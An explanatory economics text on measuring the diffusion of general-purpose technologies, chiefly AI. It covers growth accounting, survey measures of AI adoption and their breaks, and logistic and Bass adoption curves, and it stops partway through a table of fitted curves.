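# Estimating in real time how far a general-purpose technology has diffused

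## Deciding what to measure

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). They take decades to spread, and their economic effect comes later than their use. Estimating how far such a technology has diffused while it is still spreading therefore means estimating what share of its eventual effect has already arrived.

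The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology by three traits in the mid-1990s. It spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving so that costs fall for its users, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Electricity had all three. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date its era in American manufacturing from about 1894, when it supplied 1% of the power in the median industry, to about 1929, when adoption levelled off. Its price fell over that period, and manufacturers learned to build machines with their own motors. Productivity began to rise only after 1915, as those machines and central power grids spread.

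Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge that most technologies have each trait to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree. On their measures, electricity spread more widely than the computer, while the computer improved faster and led to more invention. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, appears to qualify too. OECD researchers reached that view in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*. Baily, Byrne and colleagues reached it in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, though they call their evidence suggestive.

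Whether a technology is general-purpose matters because a one-off innovation is much easier to track. It raises productivity growth while adoption spreads, and this boost fades once the market is saturated, so a count of adopters gives a fair idea of progress. A general-purpose technology affects every industry, works partly through inventions that other people build on it, and has a final effect that grows as the technology improves.

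### Productivity and growth accounting

Economists look for the effect of a technology in productivity, of which there are two main measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and its growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. Growth accounting splits output growth into these parts:

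output growth = (labour's share of costs × growth of labour) + (capital's share of costs × growth of capital) + TFP growth

Suppose that labour accounts for two thirds of an economy's costs and capital for one third. Over a year, hours worked grow by 1.5%, while capital and output each grow by 3%. Labour contributes 1 percentage point of output growth (two thirds of 1.5) and capital contributes 1 point (one third of 3), so the remaining 1 point is TFP growth. Labour productivity rises by 1.5%, which is output growth minus growth in hours. TFP growth accounts for 1 point of that, and the other half point comes from workers having more capital per hour.

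Real accounts look much the same. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output of American private businesses outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025, combined inputs grew 1.7% and TFP grew 0.8%. These figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. Labour productivity grew 2.2%, with more capital per hour contributing 0.9 points and a more skilled workforce 0.4.

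These accounts have no separate line for any particular technology. TFP growth also reflects efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between firms, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical notes*. And TFP captures only part of a technology's effect. When a company buys servers to run AI, statisticians record the purchase as capital, and the output those servers make possible appears largely in capital's contribution rather than in TFP.

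### The realised share

The realised share is the economic effect a technology has had so far, divided by the effect it will eventually have:

realised share = E(t) / E(final)

Here E(t) is the percentage by which output in year t exceeds what it would have been without the technology, and E(final) is the same percentage once the technology has had its full effect. Neither can be observed directly, because E(t) depends on a counterfactual and E(final) lies in the future.

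E(t) should be measured against an economy that lacks the technology, which has to be constructed, rather than against the past growth trend. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the personal computer did not shift that long-run rate. Measured against trend, electricity would appear to have had no effect. Timothy Taylor, who sets out this record in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. Similarly, Baily and colleagues point out that recent productivity growth already contains the gains from earlier information technology, which may be waning, so generative AI has to match those gains just to keep growth steady.

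The realised share is the technology's effect so far divided by its final effect. The effect so far can be estimated from surveys of use, experiments that time people at work, and productivity statistics. Estimating the final effect requires judging how many people will end up using the technology, for which tasks and with what gain. These judgements differ widely. Lane (2026), in *AI and the euro area economy*, cites ten-year projections of AI's effect on TFP that are about ten times apart. The uncertainties in the two effects multiply, so if the effect so far is between 0.2% and 0.4% of output and the final effect is between 2% and 10%, the realised share could be anything from 2% to 20%.

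### Four factors in the effect so far

The effect so far, E(t), is easier to estimate when split into four factors. The adoption rate is the share of firms, workers or households that use the technology. Intensity of use is how much adopters use it, such as the share of their working hours. The saving is how much time or cost each use spares them. Complementary investment is the spending on reorganisation, skills and new processes that a technology needs before it yields its benefits. Multiplying the current values of the four factors gives a rough E(t), and multiplying their final values gives a rough E(final).

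The numbers below are invented, for a technology that half of all workers already use.

| Factor | Today | Final | Today ÷ final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate (share of workers) | 50% | 80% | 0.625 |
| Intensity of use (share of adopters' hours) | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Saving (share of time spared in those hours) | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Complementary investment (share of spared time that becomes output) | 40% | 100% | 0.4 |
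| Effect on output | 0.4% | 8% | 0.05 |

Suppose half the workforce uses the technology for a tenth of its working hours and saves a fifth of that time, which frees 1% of all working hours. If firms have reorganised enough to turn 40% of the freed time into output, output is 0.4% higher. If the final effect will be an 8% rise in output, the realised share is 5%, even though adoption is 50%.

Adoption is usually the easiest of the four to count, and it tends to run ahead of the others. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 50% of American workers had used AI at work and 13% used it daily. Dividing the adoption rate by its ceiling, the level at which the adoption curve flattens out, still gives an upper limit on the realised share (0.625 in the table), provided that none of the other three factors is already above its final value. The saving might be, because people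 who gain most from a technology tend to take it up first, and the average saving can fall as others join.

Multiplying average use by average time saved can also introduce an error. Suppose that half the adopters use the technology for 18% of their hours and save 30% of that time, while the other half use it for 2% of their hours and save 10%. The averages are 10% and 20%, as in the table, and their product is 2% of adopters' time. The actual saving is 2.8%, because the heaviest users also save the largest share of the time they spend using it. Surveys that record use and saving for the same person avoid this error.

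Complementary investment is the hardest factor to observe. Training staff and redesigning a business process cost money now and pay off later, but accountants mostly book them as running costs, which distorts measured productivity in a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Complementary investment is also uneven across firms. Bresnahan observed that firms took up earlier forms of AI mainly where they had little need to reorganise, as in companies that were digital from their founding. Results from such companies overstate how far a typical firm has progressed in adopting the technology.

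The factors are not independent either. A firm that rebuilds a process around a new tool will use the tool for more hours and save more time per hour of use. The split also leaves out gains that do not come from saving time, such as new products. It is most useful as a check on adoption figures and as a list of what remains to be measured.

### A final effect that grows

The table treats the final effect of 8% as fixed, but a general-purpose technology keeps improving. Better versions can do more tasks, which raises intensity of use and the saving, and they attract people who had no use for the old ones, which raises the ceiling. Suppose the effect so far rises from 0.4% to 0.8% in two years, while improvements raise the final effect from 8% to 20%. The realised share falls from 5% to 4%, even though the technology's contribution has doubled.

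The set of tasks that machines do has historically changed a lot. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divided the work of American private businesses into tasks and estimated which ones firms had automated, and when. They then recalculated growth as if no more tasks had been automated after 1950 but machines had still improved at their actual pace. This removed 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. Most of the gain came from machines taking on tasks they could not do in 1950, or could not do cheaply enough, so an estimate based only on the tasks already automated in 1950 would have missed most of the eventual effect.

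The 87% depends on dates of automation that Jones and Tonetti got by querying an AI research tool, which is a bold step, and they describe their numbers as preliminary. It also covers all automation together, not one technology. But their explanation for the result doesn't depend on the exact figure. Tasks in production depend on one another, so the ones that improve slowest, which economists call weak links, hold back output. If machines keep getting better at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that people still do soon limit the gains in output.

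In practice, the denominator should be the potential of the technology as it exists at a stated date. An estimate that AI has delivered five per cent of what its 2026 version could eventually deliver can be tested. Measuring against everything AI will ever deliver would also require a forecast of every future version.

### Higher output or faster growth

Dating the denominator works as long as the technology raises the level of output without changing its long-run growth rate. With such a level effect, growth speeds up for some years and then returns to its old rate, leaving output permanently higher. The gain is finite, so there is a total to divide by. Norges Bank (2026) models a productivity improvement as a level effect.

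If a technology permanently raises the growth rate, its effect on output has no final total. Raising growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, for example, would make output 5% higher than otherwise after ten years, 28% higher after fifty and 63% higher after a hundred. Because the gain grows without limit, the effect at any date is zero as a share of the total.

Growth effects are a serious possibility for technologies that speed up invention. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model when they occur. The flow of new ideas depends on the stock of existing ideas and on research effort, and each step forward gets harder as the stock grows. Research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. If AI automates some of these tasks once and then stops, research effort jumps and ideas arrive faster for a while, but growth returns to its old rate, which is a level effect.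 If AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Research effort per task then keeps growing, so the economy grows faster permanently. If AI automates every research task, income in the model can become infinite at a finite date.

The historical record favours the level effect, because several earlier technologies also automated parts of research and long-run American growth did not change. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) still thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible, though weak links would slow it. In the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth accelerates for at least fifty years. It reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did.

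An estimator cannot settle that question in advance but can work around it by choosing a horizon and measuring, for example, the effect so far as a share of the effect expected by 2040. That ratio is defined in both cases, but it is only as reliable as the forecast for 2040. If that forecast is too speculative, the estimator can instead report the technology's current contribution to growth in percentage points a year, which has no denominator.

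### Who needs the estimate

- Economic forecasters need the part still to come, in percentage points of growth a year over a fixed horizon. Small differences add up. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, put American labour productivity growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, against 1.5% in the 2010s. Another decade at the faster rate would leave GDP per person 7% higher than the slower one.
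- Central banks need to know whether a rise in productivity growth will last. A brief rise mainly lowers firms' costs and may allow lower interest rates, whereas a lasting one leads people to spend and invest against future income and pushes rates up, as Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, explains. Musalem, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports a staff estimate of 25% for the probability that the American economy was in a high-growth period in early 2026. A probability like that is more use to a rate-setter than a realised share, and it has to come early: Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* warns that the usual labour-market data may not reveal which path AI is on until long after the decision.
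- Investors can use the share still to come by a given date, set against the gains that share prices already assume. Markets may be pricing in the later gains before the economy has got through the costly early years, a risk that *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) raises for AI. Investors also need an estimate of which companies will keep the gains as profit, and the realised share contains no information about that.

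## Counting who uses the technology and how much

The adoption rate has the most data of the four factors in a technology's effect so far, but published figures for AI differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. One found that 18% of firms used AI, another that 41% of workers used generative AI on the job, and the third that 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. All three figures can be right because the surveys differ in what they count, how they weight it, how far back they ask about, how they word the question, and whether they measure adoption or intensity of use.

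### Firms, workers, tasks and payments

In the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks employers every two weeks whether they use AI, 18% of firms report using it. A company of 10,000 people counts once, whether ten of them use AI or all of them do. Among workers, the share using generative AI is 41%, according to the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track the technology.

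Some employees use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it, and some firms use it in a business function although their workers don't use it for tasks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a Census supplement on AI from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. John Haltiwanger, one of the paper's authors, said in the Richmond Fed's podcast interview *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the gap was smaller than the team had expected.

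Counting users by task shows how common the technology is among workers who do the same task. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) linked workers' use of generative AI to their occupations and tasks. Workers used it in many occupations and tasks, but within most tasks fewer than half of them did. People who do very similar work often differ in whether they use AI, so use could grow a great deal without spreading to new tasks.

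Payments are a fourth unit. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of businesses in Ramp's index, which covers more than 85,000 American businesses, were adopters in September 2026. Payment records arrive quickly and don't depend on anyone's memory. But they miss free tools and AI features inside other software, as the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses.

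The bigger problem is that Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms. The Census Bureau's rate for all employers that month was about 24%, less than half of Ramp's. Ramp's data are more useful for comparing providers. OpenAI's share of paying businesses levelled off after 2025, while Anthropic's grew quickly in early 2026 and overtook it.

### Weighting by firm or by employment

Most firms are small, but most people work for large ones. The table combines Allen's figures for the size of American firms with invented adoption rates that are close to recent Census results.

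| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Adoption rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 30% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

The adoption rate is 18% if every firm counts equally and 30% if each firm counts in proportion to its staff. Bonney and colleagues found almost the same gap in real data, with 18% of firms using AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found a gap as early as 2018, when fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies but the employment-weighted rate was just over 18%.

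The employment-weighted adoption rate is the better starting point for estimating a technology's effect on output, because large firms produce more. But it overstates use because it counts everyone at an adopting firm, whether or not they use the technology. Allen treats such a rate as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

That upper bound reveals an inconsistency between the surveys. In the Census supplement, firms where workers used AI for tasks accounted for 41% of employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI themselves. Both figures could hold only if everyone at those firms used AI, which is implausible. Part of the explanation is that the Census survey leaves out public administration, among other sectors. It is also likely that some managers don't know what their staff use, or that some workers overstate their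 use.

Weighting can't explain the 78% either, because that figure is already employment-weighted and the comparable Census figure is 32%. The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives. Haltiwanger says the Census data show rates of 50% to 70% for larger firms in sectors that use AI heavily, such as information and finance, and that the two sources agree when they cover a similar mix of firms.

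Allen adds that executives know their firm's use better than other respondents, but may feel pressure to report it. About one in ten Census respondents say they do not know. In *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also attribute the disagreement between sources mostly to survey design.

### The reference period

The longer the period a question covers, the more occasional users it counts. Gallup's figure for AI use at work, for example, is 50% for any use and 13% for daily use. *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026), from the accountants' institute WICPA, reports that the 50% includes anyone who used AI at least a few times a year, and that 28% used it at least a few times a week. A headline writer could report any of the three as the adoption rate.

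In the Real-Time Population Survey for November 2025, 40.7% of workers had used generative AI at work at all, 35.2% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily that week. The survey's latest published rate, 39.2% for the second quarter of 2026, also covers use in the previous week, so it is comparable to the 35.2% and shows a rise of 4 points. Comparing it with the 40.7% would wrongly suggest that use had fallen.

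Different denominators cause similar confusion. Allen cites another survey in which 33% of workers who use generative AI do so daily. This is close to the earlier result, because the 12% of all workers who use it daily are about 30% of the 40.7% who use it at all.

### The wording of the question

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the national share of firms reporting AI use went from about 10% to about 18%.

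Allen calculates that the jump varied by industry, with the rate rising by 47% in professional, scientific and technical services and by 159% in manufacturing. This is probably because a consultancy's reports and analyses are its product, so consultants who used AI to write them already counted under the old question, while a manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements did not. Among the firms that Bonney and colleagues studied, AI was most common in sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), which are not part of production for most companies.

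Estimates of adoption also depend on how the technology is defined. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI of any kind, but 54% worked at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A count of "AI" includes machine learning that many firms adopted years ago, so it is a poor measure of how far generative AI has spread.

Surveys with similar wording can also produce very different rates if their respondents differ. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, which Benaich summarises, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. This wording is close to that of the Census, but the rate is more than three times the Census rate. McKinsey's survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

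### How much adopters use it

The Real-Time Population Survey estimates how many people use generative AI and how much they use it. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and workers estimated that this saved them 2.2% of their hours.

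Dividing hours by users gives the share of working time that the average user spends with the technology, assuming that users and non-users work similar hours. This share was about 14.5% at the start (4.1 ÷ 28.2) and about 16% at the end (6.3 ÷ 39.2). Over the two years, the share rose by about a tenth while the number of users grew by almost 40%, so most of the growth in hours came from new users.

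For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

Usage logs show faster growth. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. It measures use by counting output tokens, the pieces of words that the model produces. The total rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that were already customers in June 2025. Existing customers therefore accounted for about half of the increase, which an adoption rate would have missed because those firms already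 counted as adopters.

But tokens are a loose measure of work, because longer answers raise the count even if people use the tool for the same tasks. Tokens can't be converted into hours, so the sevenfold rise doesn't contradict the slow growth in hours per user. The data also cover only one company's product, and that company's own staff and contractors did the study.

Firms that have adopted AI tend to use it narrowly. In the Census supplement, 57% of users used it in three or fewer business functions, and Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that 64% had changed nothing about the business to use it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve Board staff, that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

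### Five measures compared

A British government survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), combines several of these units. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses and asked whether they used AI, what share of staff used it, how often, and how much the firm spent on it. Because the answers come from the same firm, they avoid the error that comes from multiplying separate averages. The survey also repeats the topics of a 2025 wave, so it can show change over time.

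| Measure | Sample | Period | Definition and latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (US Census Bureau) | 1.2 million American employers in six panels; about 200,000 receive each survey and about 20,000 answer | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks: 25.0% of firms |
| Ramp AI Index | More than 85,000 American businesses, observed through Ramp's payment data | September 2026 | Firm paid for an AI product or service that month: 55.9% |
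| Real-Time Population Survey | Nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18–64 | Second quarter of 2026 | Worker used generative AI for work in the past week: 39.2% of employed adults; 6.3% of work hours |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firm uses AI: 69%; executives' own use: 1.5 hours a week |
| British government survey | 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses | 7 January to 21 April 2026 | Whether the business uses AI, the share of staff who use it, and how often |

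The Census survey is the best of these for estimating the share of firms that use the technology, because it is large and randomly sampled. The Real-Time Population Survey comes closest to providing the data needed to estimate the effect on output, because it measures adoption and intensity of use for the same people.

### Breaks in the Census series

The Census series is also the longest run of frequent data on AI use by firms, but it has a gap and a change of question in late 2025. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023, when the Census Bureau first asked about it, to about 10% by the autumn of 2025. Then a government shutdown stopped the survey. It collected no data between 6 October and 16 November 2025 and did not fill the gap later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Collection resumed on 17 November with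 the broader question about business functions.

The consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the national results since then. The rate of AI use was 17.3% in the first survey with the new question, 19.8% in April 2026 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October. Copies of the series can look inconsistent because they date the same result differently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) dates the 19.8% to 3 May, the last day firms could answer, while Kent Applied dates it to 19 April, the end of the two weeks the question covered.

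The wording changed again on 19 October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the software developer Willison (2026), describes how an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Bureau now asks firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in any business function. The examples in the question now include generative tools for marketing, product design and coding.

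The two results published by late November were 24.2% and 25.0%. Successive surveys go to different firms, so the drop from 24.6% to 24.2% may not be a small effect of the new name. Each of the six panels answers every twelve weeks, so a fairer test compares a panel with itself. The panel that received the first "Super Intelligence" question was also the first panel of a new sample that started in late July. Its rate rose by 2.4 points in twelve weeks, from 21.8% to 24.2%. The next panel's rate rose by 2.6 points, from 22.4% to 25.0%.

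In the six surveys before the change, the national rate was on average 2.5 points higher than twelve weeks earlier. The series therefore did not move noticeably when the wording changed. A small effect could still be present, because the earlier comparisons are between the new sample and the old one, and with about 20,000 responses per survey, sampling error alone can shift a twelve-week change by about 0.7 points. The new name and the new examples could also have pushed the rate in opposite directions.

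### The reported fall at large firms

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data showing that AI use at firms with 250 or more employees fell from about 14% in July to about 12% in August. The Bureau had planned to publish one more survey with the old question on 9 October, but released it on 20 November. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used that survey to estimate that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest firms, and called demand for AI surprisingly flimsy.

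By then the old question was no longer in use. With the new one, the rate for firms with 250 or more employees was around 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% in early October, according to Willison's update of Apollo's chart. The Census Bureau found that between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose at firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly at smaller ones.

The two-point drop in the large-firm rate may have come from a change of sample. Firms with 250 or more employees make up about 2.2% of responses, or around 440 firms per survey. A rate of 13% from 440 firms has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Averaging six surveys, as Apollo's chart did, cuts this to about one point, so chance alone would not easily produce a two-point drop. But the Bureau replaces its whole sample every year, and a new one started on 14 July 2025, just as the large-firm rate peaked, so different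 large firms were answering in August than in June.

It is also possible that AI use in production fell that summer while its use in marketing and administration grew. Later Census figures cannot settle this, because the Bureau stopped asking the old question. But the Real-Time Population Survey does not support a general decline, since its work-related adoption rate grew faster between August and November 2025 than in any earlier quarter of the series.

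### Splicing a broken series

Splicing a series means adjusting the older figures so that they join up with the newer ones. The best method is to overlap the two questions for a few months, asking a random half of the sample the old one and the other half the new one. The ratio between the two rates then shows the effect of the wording. The published Census series has a gap of several weeks at the November 2025 break instead of an overlap, so some of the jump from 10% to 18% is real growth. That growth is probably less than a percentage point, since the old rate had been rising by about 4 points a year.

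Joining an old and a new series that don't overlap requires an assumption about how they relate. Multiplying the old figures by 1.8, the ratio of 18% to 10%, raises the September 2023 rate from 3.7% to 6.7% and implies that adoption grew 2.7-fold by the end of 2025. Adding 8 percentage points to every old figure instead raises the 2023 rate to 11.7% and implies that adoption grew only 1.5-fold.

An adoption curve fitted to one version would show a very different speed of diffusion from a curve fitted to the other. Multiplying assumes that use outside production grew in proportion to use within it, whereas adding assumes that 8% of firms were already using AI only outside production in 2023. Allen's industry figures are evidence against both assumptions. The ratio between the new and old rates ranges from about 1.5 to 2.6 across industries, so the national ratio must have changed as different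 industries adopted AI.

It is better here not to splice the two series. Willison's chart leaves a gap at November 2025 and calculates averages separately on each side. An estimator can still report growth within each series and use an independent survey to follow adoption across the gap. For the business-function question, growth was 7.3 points between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026.

Comparing firms' forecasts with their later AI use also requires consistent question wording. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts that share at about 14% in the last surveys with the old question. Six months later the measured rate was about 19%, but most of the difference came from the change in wording. When the wording stayed the same, expectations were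 close to actual use. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports a Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison in which just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were doing so in the second quarter of 2026.

The twelve-week comparison supports joining the figures from before and after the October 2026 change without adjustment, as long as the chart marks the date. Later releases will allow a firmer test, because by early January 2027 all six panels will have answered both versions of the question.

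## Fitting an adoption curve and estimating its ceiling

Dividing the adoption rate by its ceiling gives an upper limit on the realised share, but nobody can observe the ceiling while a technology is still spreading. Economists usually estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the data so far and extending the curve into the future. They use an S-shape because adoption tends to start slowly, speed up, and slow down again as it nears its final level.

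### The logistic curve

The most common S-curve is the logistic:

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

P(t) is the adoption rate at time t and K is the ceiling. The slope, b, sets how fast adoption moves towards the ceiling, and the constant a shifts the whole curve earlier or later in time. Adoption grows at a rate of b × P × (K − P) / K a year, so growth depends on how many people have adopted and how many eventual adopters are left. Growth is fastest when adoption is at half the ceiling.

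The economist Zvi Griliches made this curve a standard tool with a study of hybrid corn, seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines and that yields about 20% more than older varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, used yearly figures for the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 American states and 132 smaller districts. Rearranging the logistic equation gives a straight line:

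ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

For each area, Griliches plotted the data on special graph paper and tried different values of K until the points fell roughly on a line, then estimated a and b with an ordinary regression. Griliches left out years when acreage was below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling, because small errors in the data for those years cause large errors in the line. The curves fitted closely, and five of them show how much the states differed.

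| State | Year hybrids reached 10% of ceiling | Slope b | Ceiling K | Years from 12% to 88% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 3.9 |
| Nebraska | 1939 | 0.62 | 97% | 6.4 |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 65% | 9.3 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 8.9 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 7.8 |

The last column uses a rule of thumb from *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960). The climb from 12% to 88% takes four years with a slope of 1 and eight years with a slope of 0.5.

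### Why profit explained slopes and ceilings

Hybrid corn raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so farmers gained more bushels per acre where yields were already high, and more in total where they grew more corn. Two measures of profit, yield before hybrids and corn acreage per farm, explained about two thirds of the differences in slope between states and about 70% of the differences in ceilings.

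Profit affects the slope of the adoption curve because farmers doubted the new seed and tested it. Almost nobody in Iowa planted a whole crop with hybrids at the first attempt. A large gain stands out from ordinary variation in harvests after fewer trials, so farmers convinced themselves sooner when the gain was large.

The ceiling depends on how many farmers would profit from switching to hybrid seed. Every farmer did where the average gain was high, but where it was low, some would have lost money and kept the old seed. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land, and their share settled at roughly 30% to 60%.

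Griliches reports that the logistic curve also fitted Edwin Mansfield's data well when industrial firms adopted diesel locomotives, continuous mining machines and other equipment. Most of the difference in how fast these innovations spread came from how profitable they were and how much money a firm had to invest at the start.

This evidence compares places and products and is weaker on changes over time. Griliches tried to explain yearly changes in hybrid use from prices and yields, but the upward trend was so strong that these variables added nothing significant. The logistic equation has the same weakness, because time alone moves adoption along the curve. Griliches later admitted that he was not entirely happy with this.

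Ceilings can also move. In 1957 Griliches put the ceiling for hybrid corn at 53% in Louisiana and 60% in Mississippi, but three years later he expected the South to settle at about 70% to 80%. Better hybrids, a better market for corn or a large change in acreage could each change the ceiling. AI's ceiling can move too, and AI products improve much faster than seed did.

### Imitation or thresholds

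Economists and marketing researchers disagree about why adoption curves bend, and the explanation matters for the ceiling. One family of models treats adoption as contagious. Mansfield argued that a firm is more likely to adopt when more of its competitors have, because their experience reduces the risk. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, extended the idea in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

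dP/dt = (p + q × P/K) × (K − P)

The first bracket is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so in a given year. It has two terms added together: a constant p, for people who act on advertising or their own judgement, and the strength of imitation, q, times the share who have already adopted. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic with b equal to q.

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann reviewed 213 applications of such models in 1990 and found averages of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, 3% of potential adopters take up the product in the first year. When adoption reaches half its ceiling, the remaining potential adopters are taking it up at a rate of 22% a year. Growth peaks after about six years.

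The threshold account needs no contagion. Firms differ in how much they would gain, and each adopts when its own gain exceeds the cost:

P(t) = share of firms whose gain exceeds the cost at time t

In 1966 Paul David used farm size to explain the spread of the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest. In the early 1850s a reaper paid for itself only on farms with about 46 acres or more of grain. As farm wages rose relative to the price of the machine, the threshold fell to about 35 acres, and farmers with less land began to buy reapers. If most firms would gain a moderate amount from a technology and few would gain much more or much less, a steadily falling cost produces an S-curve, because adoption becomes worthwhile first for the few with the largest gains, then for the many in the middle, and last for the few with the smallest gains.

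In the contagion models, the ceiling is a fixed number of potential adopters, and the curve flattens as fewer of them remain. In the threshold account, the curve flattens when the cost stops falling or few firms remain near the threshold. A cheaper or better product can then restart growth, so a plateau doesn't prove that adoption has reached its final level.

Census data on AI partly support the threshold account. In Willison's averages, AI use falls from 40.7% at firms with 250 or more employees to 27.9% at those with 50 to 99, as expected if large firms spread a fixed cost over more work. But firms with one to four employees, at 23.3%, use AI slightly more than firms with five to nineteen. A chatbot subscription costs little to set up, so size probably matters less for adopting one than it did for adopting reapers.

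### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

When adoption is far below its ceiling, the logistic curve is almost exactly an exponential one:

P(t) ≈ K × exp(a + bt)

Doubling K and lowering a to compensate leaves this expression unchanged, so until growth starts to slow, the data fit a high ceiling and a low one equally well.

In Kent Applied's copy of the Census Bureau's series for AI use in any business function, the rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The two surveys are 322 days apart, or 0.88 years.

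If the ceiling K is 30%, ln(P / (K − P)) is ln(17.3 / 12.7), or 0.31, at the first date and ln(24.6 / 5.4), or 1.52, at the second. It rises by 1.21 in 0.88 years, so b is 1.37 a year. The same steps with ceilings of 60% and 100% give two more curves, and all three pass exactly through both points.

| Ceiling K | Slope b (per year) | Share of final adoption reached by October 2026 | Forecast, October 2027 | Forecast, October 2028 | Forecast, October 2030 |
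|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 82% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 30.0% |
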